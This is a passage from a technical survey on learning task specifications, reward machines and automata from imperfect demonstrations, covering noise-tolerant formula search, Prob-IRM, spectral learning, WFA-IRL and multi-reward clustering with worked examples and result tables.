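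A learner can use a demonstration that violates the specification as a negative example if it is correctly labeled. The violation becomes an error in the data when nobody judges the runs and the learner counts every demonstration as a success, and it is then indistinguishable from a wrong label.

In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus inferred rules for using programming interfaces from recorded program runs that could contain bugs. They assumed that a working program mostly uses an interface correctly, and summarised the frequent patterns as state machines.

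### Tolerating a fixed share of wrong labels

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data*, look for the smallest LTL formula that misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the traces. Their article extends a conference paper by the same team, *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021). The input is a set of traces labelled as successes or failures, and

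loss = number of traces on which the formula and the label disagree / number of traces.

The size of a formula is the number of different subformulas it contains.

Suppose there are ten runs of the key route and ten of the shortcut, with zero to nine waits at the start. The only wrong label marks the shortcut without a wait as a success. The formula F *key* ("the agent eventually holds the key") has size 2, because it contains *key* and F *key*. It disagrees with one label in twenty, so its loss is 0.05, and the search returns it if κ = 0.05. If κ = 0, the formula must also accept the mislabelled run, and the smallest such formula has size 5. An example is F *key* ∨ X *door*, where ∨ means "or" and X means "at the next step". This formula accepts any run that enters the doorway on the first move, even if the agent never holds the key.

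The tolerance κ does not distinguish wrong labels from rare failures. Suppose all twenty labels are right, but one of the failures is a run that fetches the key and then stops in the doorway. F *key* misclassifies this run, so the formula's loss is again 0.05 and the search still returns it. The search therefore treats as noise the only trace showing that fetching the key is not enough.

The search uses a MaxSAT solver, which assigns true or false to each variable to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

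1. Start with formulas of size n = 1.
2. Introduce variables for the formula's structure (which operator or proposition each of its n parts contains, and how the parts connect) and for whether each part is true at each step of each trace.
3. Add hard constraints, which the solver must satisfy. They ensure that the formula is well formed and that the truth values follow the rules of LTL. For example, X *door* is true at step 3 exactly when *door* is true at step 4.
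4. Add one soft constraint per trace, which the solver may break. It requires the formula's verdict to match the label, and its weight is 1 divided by the number of traces.
5. If the solver can satisfy soft constraints with a total weight of at least 1 − κ, return the formula. Otherwise, increase n by one and repeat.

Gaglione and colleagues prove that, if no trace appears with both labels, this search always ends with the smallest formula whose loss is at most κ. Content errors can give the same trace both labels. For example, a successful run that takes the key route with a dead key sensor leaves the same trace as a failed run that takes the shortcut after two waits. If such conflicts raise every formula's loss above κ, the search never stops.

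They tested the method on 148 sets of traces generated from 12 common LTL patterns, then flipped up to 5% of the labels in each set. The table compares the method with Neider and Gavran's exact search, which it builds on. Each run had a 900-second limit.

| Method | Timeouts, correct labels | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average time, correct labels | Average time, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
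| Exact search | 36 | 124 | 293 s | 781 s |
| Tolerant search, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 218 s | 549 s |
| Tolerant search, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 212 s | 276 s |
| Decision tree of small formulas, κ = 0.05 | 7 | 38 | 75 s | 282 s |

Tolerance makes noisy data easier to handle, partly because the search can stop at shorter formulas. But Gaglione and colleagues report only running times and formula sizes, not how often the method found the formula that generated the data. The shorter running times at κ = 0.1 may therefore come from accepting a cruder description.

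Each part added to a formula can also make the search much longer. In a test on simulated robot movements, a signal temporal logic formula of size 2 misclassified 19.3% of the traces and took 37 seconds to find. A formula of size 3 misclassified 15.7% but took 38 minutes.

### Considering what the sensor may have missed

Fahim and colleagues address errors in the content of traces. They replace each recorded trace with a group of all traces of the same length that differ from it in at most k places, where a place is the truth value of one proposition at one step. The formula must fit at least one trace in each group, except for a fraction κ of the groups.

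A trace with 10 steps and 3 propositions has 30 truth values that could be wrong. Its group contains 1 + 30 = 31 traces at k = 1 and 31 + (30 × 29)/2 = 466 at k = 2. The solver must evaluate the formula on all of them, so the method slows down quickly as k grows.

In the corridor, one change makes the trace recorded with the dead key sensor consistent with the true task. The group of {}, {}, {}, {door}, {goal} includes {}, {key}, {}, {door}, {goal}, which satisfies the full specification. The second trace is not what happened, since the agent kept the key until the end, but including it stops the faulty record from ruling out the right formula.

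The rule that one trace per group is enough also makes it easier for wrong formulas to fit. If any place may be wrong, even at k = 1 the formula *door*, meaning "the agent is in the doorway at the first step", fits every possible dataset. The learner can suppose that the sensor missed the doorway at the first step of a success, or reported it by mistake at the first step of a failure. One of the formulas that Fahim and colleagues learned is longer than unrestricted groups would require, so they probably avoided this problem by allowing changes only to one proposition within a short window of steps. Users can also name propositions that the formula must contain.

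Fahim and colleagues first experimented with a heating and cooling system. The true rule was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), where → means "if … then". Under this rule, whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning (AC) must be on at the next step. The hint was that AC and *occupied* must appear in the learned formula. They altered the traces and compared their method with Gaglione and colleagues' tolerant search, giving both the same hint.

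| Altered proposition and steps | Tolerant search with the hint | Group method |
|---|---|---|
| AC, steps 3–4 | G(AC → F occupied), 2.3 s | G(AC → occupied), 16.7 s |
| hot, steps 1–4 | G(AC → occupied), 0.86 s | G(AC → occupied), 27.2 s |
| occupied, steps 2–3 | AC → G occupied, 0.8 s | G(AC → occupied), 6.5 s |
| occupied, steps 3–4 | (F AC) U occupied, 0.84 s | ((F occupied U AC) → AC) → G AC, 73.1 s |

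In three of the four cases, the group method found a stable link between occupancy and air conditioning, but it reversed the implication and left out the temperature. A controller that never turns on the air conditioning therefore satisfies the learned formula, G(AC → occupied), but breaks the true rule whenever the room is hot and occupied.

The second experiment used six common patterns with propositions x₀ and x₁.

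| True formula | Tolerant search with a hint | Group method |
|---|---|---|
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | x₁ → G x₀, 1.3 s | G(x₁ → x₀), 4.3 s |
| F x₁ → (¬x₀ U x₁) | (x₀ → x₁) U x₁, 6 s | ¬x₀ U x₁, 23.5 s |
| G ¬x₀ | ¬x₀, 2 s | ¬x₀, 7.1 s |
| (G ¬x₀) ∨ F(x₀ ∧ F x₁) | x₁ → X x₀, 1.7 s | (x₁ → x₀) U x₀, 5.2 s |
| F x₀ | x₀, 0.05 s | x₀, 0.05 s |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₀ U x₁, 1.04 s | x₀ U x₁, 30.5 s |

Fahim and colleagues count five of these six results as partial recoveries, judging closeness to the true formula by inspection and leaving a numerical measure to future work. None is equivalent to the true formula, and three match formulas the tolerant search found in the same time or less. The hint seems to account for much of the improvement over the original tolerant search, which often returned a single proposition and, for "x₀ never holds", returned "x₀ always holds".

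### Prob-IRM: learning a reward machine from uncertain events

If the sensors' error rates are known, a learner can estimate how likely each event is instead of allowing a fixed number of changes. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Prob-IRM that does this, and Parać and colleagues extended it in a 2026 journal article. Prob-IRM learns from the traces an agent produces while it trains rather than from a fixed set of demonstrations.

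The first step is to turn each sensor reading into a belief using Bayes' rule. In the office grid, 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. Suppose the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine. When it fires, the probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine is

0.99 × 2/108 / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Even a very accurate sensor gives many false alarms about rare events. Rounding beliefs to "yes" or "no" is risky, because the result depends on the cut-off. In a test where 80% of reported events were real, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event.

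Prob-IRM instead draws ten possible traces from each uncertain trace, including each event with a probability equal to the belief in it. It removes empty steps and consecutive repeats, and gives each distinct trace a penalty for misclassifying it. The penalty is larger if the trace came up often, and smaller if its class (goal reached, dead end or unfinished) is common. A logic-learning program called ILASP then looks for the reward machine with the lowest

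score = length of the program that describes the machine + penalties of the traces it misclassifies.

Minimising this score can exclude valid behaviour as well as noise. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the task is to visit either A or B, each transition adds 6 to the length, and the penalties sum to 10. After one visit to each place, both traces have a penalty of 5. A machine that accepts only A scores 6 + 5 = 11, while the correct machine scores 12, so the learner ignores B. With more visits, the learner can switch between accepting only A and accepting only B, even if the sensors are perfect. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely, because the number of new traces needed for a switch eventually grows exponentially.

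A trained agent tends to repeat one successful route and stop producing other informative traces. To limit the resulting loss of valid but rare behaviour, Prob-IRM also generates example traces from its previous reward machine.

The machine's state is always uncertain, so the agent keeps a probability for each state and uses these probabilities to choose actions. At the end of each episode, it calculates −log(probability it gave to the true outcome). If the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability below about 55%, Prob-IRM learns a new machine. It adopts the new machine only if it scores better, and then retrains the agent's policy from scratch.

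The journal article compares Prob-IRM with an agent that has a correct handcrafted machine, a recurrent neural network that must remember past events without a machine, and ISA, an earlier method that learns a machine but treats its sensor readings as correct. Sensor confidence is the probability that a reported event happened. The noise affected either only the sensor for the first event in each task or, in the second task, both the coffee and mail sensors.

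| Task | Prob-IRM compared with the handcrafted machine | Recurrent network | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | As good at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, but slower to train | Unreliable at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Comparable at all levels | Fails at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Four places in order | Comparable at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Fails at all levels | Good at 1.0, fails at 0.9 and 0.8 |
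| Touch red, green and blue balls in order | Close at all levels | Much slower to train | Good at 1.0, much worse at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | As good at all levels | Slower, but succeeds | Good at 1.0, worse at 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Touch four balls in order | Succeeds at all levels | Fails at all levels | Fails even at 1.0 |

The weaker result for four places at 0.8 came from one especially difficult set of maps. ISA failed the last task with perfect sensors largely because the set-up gave it so many examples at once that it ran out of time.

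In one test where all the relevant sensors were noisy, the machine learned by Prob-IRM outperformed the handcrafted one. Each false alarm slightly raised the probability that the handcrafted machine assigned to the task being complete, until episodes ended too early. This probability rose more slowly in the learned machine. A machine that describes the task exactly is therefore not always the best one to use with unreliable sensors.

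Longer tasks are harder to learn. At a confidence of 0.8, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If each of five events is right 80% of the time, only about a third of successful traces are free of errors.

The 2024 version, which used tables instead of neural networks, also tested a confidence of 0.5. It often matched the handcrafted machine, but did worse at 0.5 on the coffee-and-mail task and at both 0.8 and 0.5 on the four-places task. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, training at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and Parać and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.75.

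Prob-IRM also treats repeated readings as independent evidence. If the coffee sensor fires when the agent enters a cell and keeps firing while the agent stays there for two more steps, the agent's belief that it has found coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues saw little effect in their experiments, but a broken sensor that makes the same error at every step could do more harm.

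### When the demonstrator is at fault

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always knows whether it reached the goal or a dead end. A demonstrator's violation is then useful, because the shortcut counts as a dead end and so shows the learner that the key matters. Learning is harder when nobody has judged the demonstrations.

The tolerant search helps little there, because it needs failures as well as successes. Even with a separate set of known failures, κ must be at least as large as the share of wrong labels. Clerical errors may be rare and random, but people are most likely to break rules that are inconvenient to follow, so violations can be common for the rules a learner most needs to discover, such as the detour to fetch the key.

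The group method can misclassify a violation as a sensor fault. The shortcut {}, {door}, {goal} is one change away from {}, {key, door}, {goal}, which satisfies the full specification. The method then keeps the true formula, but only because it treats the missing key as a sensor error, and it does not detect that the demonstrator failed.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' likelihood does allow for demonstrators who fail, but it assumes that the traces are accurate. One could combine such a model of the demonstrator with Prob-IRM's model of the sensors, though the two kinds of error would be hard to separate. Suppose that a demonstrator skips the key with probability f, and that the sensor misses the key for a whole run with probability m. The share of traces without a key is then

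f + (1 − f) × m.

If this share is 30%, the demonstrators may skip the key 30% of the time while the sensor works perfectly, or they may always fetch it while the sensor misses it 30% of the time. Fetching the key takes two extra steps, so the timing is some evidence of whether a demonstrator fetched it, but a demonstrator who waits for two steps takes just as long. Prob-IRM discards this evidence when it removes empty steps.

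Testing the sensor separately would help. If it misses the key in 10% of runs, then f = (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 22%, and a trace without a key has about a 74% chance of being a real shortcut. But this does not show whether the demonstrators who took the shortcut made a mistake or the task never required the key. To determine that, the learner needs a reliable judgement of the outcome or an assumption about how often demonstrators break the rules.

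## How noise and diversity change the size of what is learned

Imperfect demonstrations can make the learned description of a task larger or smaller than the task requires. Size here means the number of states in an automaton, subformulas in a formula, or separate reward functions. A learner that must reproduce every recorded trace needs extra states or clauses to account for the errors, while one that may ignore some traces can miss rare but genuine requirements.

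### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

The effect is easiest to calculate for weighted automata, because linear algebra gives their smallest possible size. A weighted automaton with m states has a starting vector α, a final vector β and, for each symbol σ that can appear in a trace, an m × m matrix W_σ. It gives a trace σ₁σ₂…σ_T the score

h(σ₁σ₂…σ_T) = αᵀ W_σ₁ W_σ₂ … W_σT β.

The vector obtained by multiplying from the left records progress so far, much as the current state does in an ordinary automaton.

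Suppose the door in the corridor now has a strong lock, so pushing it without the key does nothing. The only symbols are k, for picking up the key, and d, for trying to open the door. The perfect run is kd. The rule "any number of failed attempts, then kd" needs three states: no key, key in hand, and door open. The automaton has initial vector α = (1, 0, 0) and final vector β = (0, 0, 1). In the first state, d changes nothing and k moves the automaton to the second state, where d moves it to the third. On dkd, the vector stays at (1, 0, 0) after the first d, then becomes (0, 1, 0) and finally (0, 0, 1), so the score is 1. On dd, it stays at (1, 0, 0), so the score is 0.

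The Hankel matrix of a scoring function has a row for every possible beginning of a trace and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the score of that beginning followed by that ending. The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) explains that a weighted automaton for the function exists only if this rank is finite, and that the rank equals the number of states in the smallest one. Two beginnings with identical rows get the same score with every ending, so the automaton need not distinguish them.

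The table lists the endings that lead to a score of 1 after each beginning, for three different scoring functions.

| Beginning | Only kd scores 1 | kd and dkd score 1 | Any number of d's, then kd, scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | kd | kd, dkd | kd, dkd, ddkd, … |
| d | none | kd | kd, dkd, ddkd, … |
| k | d | d | d |
| kd | (nothing) | (nothing) | (nothing) |
| Rank | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Fitting only kd takes three states. Adding dkd raises the number to four, and adding ddkd raises it to five. In general, an exact fit to every run with up to n failed attempts takes n + 3 states, because the automaton has to count the attempts. The more permissive rule does not count them, so it needs only three. An exactly fitted automaton therefore grows with the variety of the errors, even if the true task does not, but repeated copies of the same run add no states.

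### Fitting fewer states than the data require

A learner can deliberately use fewer states. *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning* (2017) notes that reproducing the training data exactly takes as many states as the rank of the data's Hankel matrix, while a smaller automaton gives a low-rank approximation, which spectral learning finds.

1. Choose a finite set of beginnings and endings from the demonstrations, and fill in the matrix H with the score of each combination. For each symbol σ, also fill in a matrix H_σ with the scores when σ comes between the beginning and the ending.
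2. Compute the singular value decomposition H = UΛVᵀ. The diagonal of Λ holds the singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the matrix.
3. Keep only the m largest singular values, and set P = U_m and S = Λ_m V_mᵀ.
4. Set W_σ = P⁺ H_σ S⁺, where ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. The row of P for the empty beginning gives α, and the column of S for the empty ending gives β.

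If kd, dkd and ddkd score 1 and every other trace scores 0, the singular values are 2.25, 1.73, 1.73, 0.80 and 0.55. The drop after the third value suggests keeping the first three.

| Trace | Score in the data | Score with 5 states | Score with 3 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| kd | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| dkd | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| ddkd | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| dddkd | 0 (nobody did this) | 0 | 0.30 |

The smaller automaton contains the loop in the true rule, but each failed attempt multiplies the score by about 0.63 instead of leaving it unchanged. If a trace needs a score of 0.5 to count as a success, the automaton rejects the demonstrated trace ddkd. If the threshold is 0.25, it correctly accepts dddkd, which nobody demonstrated. The traces it accepts therefore depend on the threshold as well as the number of states.

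The outcome is different if the matrix records how often each trace occurs. Suppose 90% of runs are kd, 9% are dkd and 1% are ddkd, roughly as happens when the demonstrator tries the locked door with probability 0.1 each time. The first three singular values are about 0.9 and the other two are below 0.002, so three states fit almost perfectly. A slip with constant probability adds no states, because a single loop with weight 0.1 describes it. But the frequency of a trace does not show whether it was a success.

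*Singular value automata and approximate minimization* (2017) says that in practice one can choose the number of states by model selection, which compares candidates of different sizes. *LATMOS* (2025) tested spectral learning on 1,000 random walks through each of several known automata, varying the ratio of learned to true states. It describes this ratio as a critical setting that may be hard to tune when the true automaton is unknown, as it always is with real demonstrations.

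### WFA-IRL: an automaton and a cost from the same demonstrations

Wang and Atanasov used spectral learning in WFA-IRL, which learns a weighted automaton for the task and a cost for each state and action. The automaton determines when the task is complete, and the costs determine the best way to complete it.

The learner receives demonstrations in different environments, each with a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It merges consecutive identical symbols, then tries automata of increasing rank until one reproduces the scores. It then plans in the product space, where a state combines the agent's situation with the automaton's current vector. Any state whose vector gives a score above the threshold is a goal, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the minimum-weight path that completes the task.

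A neural network estimates the costs. The learner assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator and adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions more likely. Each update lowers the estimated cost along the best path that starts with the demonstrated action and raises it along the best paths that start with other actions. The learner trains the network only on successful runs, but uses both successful and failed runs to learn the automaton.

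Wang and Atanasov tested three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with objects. In the first, the agent picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. In the second, it opens three doors on the way to a goal. In the third, it moves a ball that blocks a door, unlocks the door with a key and picks up a box. Each training set contained 32 successful runs and 128 failed runs from random exploration. The successful runs came from a demonstrator that either always acts optimally (temperature 0) or sometimes errs (temperature 0.5).

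The table gives the rank of the best automaton and the average return on 64 new maps. GAIL, one of the methods compared, trains a policy until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrator | Rank | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | WFA-IRL without the automaton | WFA-IRL | Demonstrator's return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal | Optimal | 5 | 0.364 | 0.483 | 0.683 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
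| Key, door, goal | Noisy | 9 | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.798 |
| Three doors, goal | Optimal | 6 | 0.338 | 0.274 | 0.652 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Three doors, goal | Noisy | 9 | 0.307 | 0.185 | 0.488 | 0.642 | 0.668 | 0.776 |
| Ball, key, door, box | Optimal | 7 | 0.284 | 0.342 | 0.566 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Ball, key, door, box | Noisy | 11 | 0.192 | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.602 | 0.639 | 0.734 |

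In every task, the automata learned from noisy demonstrations needed three or four more states than those learned from optimal ones. These larger automata were still useful, since removing the automaton reduced performance by 0.15 to 0.21 with noisy demonstrations, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 with optimal ones. But the agent that learned from noisy demonstrations did slightly worse than its demonstrator in all three tasks, which matters for whether a learned cost function transfers.

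Too little variety also caused a problem. In the third task, the optimal demonstrators always moved the ball before picking up the key. On one of the test maps, it was more efficient to carry the key towards the door first and then move the ball. This order never appeared in the demonstrations, so the automaton rejected it and the agent took a less efficient route. The automaton was smaller than the one learned from noisy data, but it required an order that was only a coincidence in the demonstrations.

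### Errors and variety can have the same effect

Wang and Atanasov attribute the larger automata to the more diverse event sequences in suboptimal runs. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of the number of errors, because raising the temperature increased both. Since the method merges repeated symbols, many pauses would not affect the rank, so the extra states probably come from errors that changed which events happened or their order.

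Either cause is enough by itself. Suppose the task in the corridor is to fetch the key (k) and a cup of coffee (c) in either order, then open the door (d). The table shows the rank needed to fit different sets of successful runs exactly.

| Recorded successes | Contain errors | Vary | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| kcd | No | No | 4 |
| kcd, ckd | No | Yes | 5 |
| dkcd | Yes | No | 5 |
| kcd, ckd, dkcd, dckd | Yes | Yes | 6 |

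A learned automaton might have five states because there are two equally good orders for the steps, or because every demonstrator makes the same mistake. The true rule, which allows any number of failed attempts at the door, also needs five states. We therefore can't tell from the automaton's size whether the learner has found useful alternatives, bad habits or the actual task.

To separate the causes, an experiment would need perfect demonstrations with varying amounts of diversity, and erroneous ones in which the errors were either always the same or always different. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the size of a learned automaton in this way. *DeepDFA* (2024) comes fairly close, comparing a neural method for learning automata with L* extraction, an older technique that derives an automaton from a trained recurrent network. L* extraction greatly overestimated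 the number of states, possibly because of overfitting, while the neural method stayed near the true number. The paper also adds noise to the input symbols, but in those tests it examines how fast performance declines.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) measures how the size of a learned automaton changes with the amount of data. On traces from SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software, the automaton's fit stopped improving after a few hundred traces, but it kept growing, reaching 25 states as rare command patterns appeared. In three other collections, with fewer than 500 training traces each, the final automata had 8 to 10 states, and 40 traces or fewer were enough for a nearly perfect fit. The state count was the same across five random splits of each dataset, so the growth was not due to chance in sampling. But this measures variety rather than noise, since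 a rare command may be a mistake or the right response to an unusual problem.

### When tolerance removes real structure

A learner that favors small descriptions and allows errors can leave out part of the task. The rules that Fahim and colleagues learned for air conditioning omitted the temperature, and the length penalty in Prob-IRM can have the same effect. In one toy example from Parac and colleagues, the best-scoring program is empty.

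How this balance changes with more data depends on what the learner tolerates. Suppose a parcel blocks the doorway on one day in fifty, and the agent must move it. Demonstrations on those days look like errors to a learner that does not know about parcels. The learner could set the balance in at least three ways.

With a fixed tolerance, such as the share κ of traces that Gaglione and colleagues' method allows to be misclassified, the learner returns the smallest formula within that limit. If κ is 5%, a rule that matters in only 2% of the runs can be left out, however many demonstrations there are. Lowering κ to 1% would force the learner to account for that rule, but also for any mistake that occurs in 2% of the runs.

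Suppose that, under a description-length penalty like Prob-IRM's, the rule about the parcel adds 6 to the total length and each unexplained trace adds 1. Including the rule then shortens the total once it explains more than six traces, which takes a little over 300 demonstrations. A recurring mistake that affects 2% of the runs also becomes worth including at that point. More data therefore recovers rare rules, but it also causes the learner to encode common mistakes as structure unless the penalty grows with the dataset.

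The effect of truncating the rank depends on what the Hankel matrix contains. If the entries are frequencies, patterns that occur in a small share of runs tend to have small singular values and disappear first, however large the dataset. If the entries are scores of 1 or 0, as in WFA-IRL's training data, a success that happened once can count as much as one that happened a hundred times. Truncation then favours patterns that many different traces share. In the example with kd, dkd and ddkd, it kept the three stages of the task and blurred the number of failed attempts.

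None of these settings can distinguish a rare rule from an equally rare mistake, because both contribute to the data in the same way. Collecting more demonstrations on days with parcels would help, since demonstrators should follow a real rule in nearly all of them. It would also help to ask someone what happens if the agent leaves the parcel where it is.

### Several aims instead of one

Diversity also affects the number of reward functions. If demonstrators want different things, no single reward explains them all, and a learner can divide the demonstrations into groups with one reward each. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning demonstrations to groups and improving the groups' rewards. For K groups, where group k has a share ρₖ of the demonstrations, it repeats two steps:

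1. Calculate the probability that demonstration n belongs to group k, which is ρₖ × Pr(demonstration n | reward k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all groups.
2. Fit each reward again, weighting every demonstration by its probability of belonging to that group, and set ρₖ to the average of these probabilities.

In the earlier example, one expert picks the better of two actions 95% of the time, and three biased novices pick it 20% of the time. A single reward fitted to all four people ranks the actions in the wrong order. With two groups and enough choices from each person, EM separates the expert from the novices and fits a separate reward to each group. The novices' choices then no longer outweigh the expert's, but the method does not determine which reward to pursue, or whether the novices are mistaken or want something else.

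Differences in skill can also look like differences in aim. If an expert and an unbiased novice want the same thing, but the method gives everyone the same rationality parameter β, it infers a reward difference of 3 from the expert's choices and 0.5 from the novice's. Both rewards rank the actions in the same order, yet EM may put the two people in separate groups. Estimating β for each person removes this source of extra groups.

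Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applied EM to students' decisions in a tutoring system. The method, EM-EDM, clustered 53 demonstrations by their hidden rewards and learned a policy for each cluster. It predicted students' decisions better than other apprenticeship methods and two deep reinforcement learning policies did. A second method, THEMES, also lets the reward change partway through a demonstration, and it outperformed methods that do not. These results suggest that a single reward was too small a description of the students' behaviour. Islam also found that adding lower-quality demonstrations without ranking them made performance worse, so a method that allows for several rewards still needs to model quality.

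EM requires someone to choose K, and the best achievable likelihood never falls as K increases. In the extreme case, every demonstration has its own reward. Dirichlet-process IRL instead puts a prior on the groupings. After n demonstrations, the next one joins an existing group of size m with probability m / (n + c) and starts a new group with probability c / (n + c). The concentration parameter c controls how readily new groups form. The expected number of groups among N demonstrations, before the learner looks at the behaviour itself, is

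c/c + c/(c + 1) + … + c/(c + N − 1).

With c = 1, the expected number of rewards under the prior is about 2.9 for 10 demonstrations, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. With c = 5, it is 15.7 for 100 demonstrations. The expected number therefore grows slowly with the data, even if everyone has the same aim.

The behaviour can easily override this prior. Suppose 999 demonstrations already form one group and c = 1. The next demonstration starts a new group if a new reward explains it about 1,000 times better, after averaging over the rewards that the prior allows. A reward that makes each action 1.6 times as likely reaches that factor after 15 steps. In long demonstrations, a small systematic error, such as always pausing at doors, can therefore be mistaken for a separate aim.

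### Separating a shared task from personal styles

Completely separate rewards ignore what the demonstrators have in common. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, introduced REPRESENT, which describes people who perform the same task in different styles. The reward for style i is

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢ × R̃ᵢ,

where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, R̃ᵢ is a reward for the style, and αᵢ sets the weight of the style. With M styles, the description consists of M + 1 reward networks.

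REPRESENT first applies the initial steps of SSRR to each style separately, giving each its own S-shaped curve of performance against noise. It then trains all the reward networks together with three loss terms. The first makes each combined reward match its curve. The second penalises the squared size of the style rewards, which pushes as much as possible into the shared reward. The third is meant to make each combined reward score its own style's demonstrations above those of other styles.

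As in IRLEED, the data alone do not determine the split, so it depends on the penalty, and a mistake common to all styles would be learned as part of the task.

Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on three simulated robots, each with two styles of mediocre demonstrations. To produce the demonstrations, they rewarded policies both for doing the task and for behaving differently from each other, and stopped training early. The next table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards. For SSRR, it compares learning from the merged demonstrations with learning from each style separately.

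| Robot | REPRESENT, shared reward | SSRR, merged | REPRESENT, each style | SSRR, each style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.94 and 0.96 | 0.93 and 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 and 0.93 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Double pendulum | 1.00 | −0.27 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.43 and 0.95 |

SSRR performs clearly worse when the styles are merged, even though merging doubles the amount of data. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, treating each style separately removes most of this loss. The shared reward improves the correlation only slightly more, but it makes a larger difference to the resulting policies.

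| Robot | Demonstrations, each style | SSRR, each style | REPRESENT, each style | REPRESENT, shared reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,198 and 1,588 | 1,188 and 1,563 | 1,316 and 2,893 | 1,692 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,243 and 1,173 | −256 and 2,014 | 3,930 and 3,861 | 3,540 |
| Double pendulum | 862 and 1,218 | 9,290 and 9,315 | 9,351 and 9,350 | 9,351 |

If R₀ were exactly the true task reward, an agent trained well on R₀ alone should do at least as well on the task as one also trained on a style reward. On Hopper, the agent trained on R₀ alone had a return of 1,692, compared with 2,893 when the second style's reward was included, so the style rewards there apparently still contain information about the task. Removing the penalty on the size of the style rewards raised the return from R₀ alone to 1,785 but lowered the returns for the two styles to 1,090 and 2,269.

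People also controlled a simulated robot arm by keyboard to move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The return is the negative distance to the target, summed over time. The demonstrations had returns of −122.9 and −174.5, REPRESENT's two style policies had returns of −121.9 and −169.2, and the policy for the shared reward had a return of −106.5, so removing the styles helped in this case.

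REPRESENT requires each demonstration to be labeled with its style and does not discover how many styles there are. Nearly all the tests used two styles. With a third style on HalfCheetah, the policy for the shared reward earned 2,901, compared with 3,540 for two styles. This is still more than twice the demonstrators' average, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work with dozens of people who each have their own habits.

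### What an optimal policy reveals about a reward machine

Even without noise, behaviour may not determine the size of the task description. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies the case where the learner knows exactly how an optimal demonstrator acts after every history up to a certain length. The learner sees the atomic propositions but neither the rewards nor the reward machine's state. The demonstrator's objective includes a bonus for randomness, so its optimal policy is a Boltzmann policy, whose probabilities the learner knows.

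If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different states of the reward machine. In the corridor, someone on the start cell mostly goes left before fetching the key and mostly goes right afterwards, so the machine needs at least two states. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. Ordinary IRL then assigns rewards to the transitions.

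Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length

(number of environment states) × (maximum number of machine states)²

are always long enough to find a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. To see why, run the true machine and the learned machine side by side. Together with the environment, they have at most this many joint states. A longer history must visit one of them twice, and the learner can cut out the loop without changing where either machine ends up. Any disagreement between the machines therefore already shows up in shorter histories.

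In practice, much shorter histories may be enough. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 16-cell grid. The formula gives a length of 256, but histories of length 6 identified everything about the machine except the names of its states. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the required length to 9 because the agent then took more steps to go through the stages.

The smallest machine can still be smaller than the true one, because an optimal demonstrator reveals only the distinctions that affect its behaviour. In a block-stacking task, a robot had to build two configurations in order and avoid a forbidden one. It received a reward of 1 forever after success and 0 forever after failure. In both cases its actions no longer affected the reward, so it acted at random. Because the behaviour was identical, the learner merged success and failure into one state, which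 gave a machine with three states instead of four. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the histories they used.

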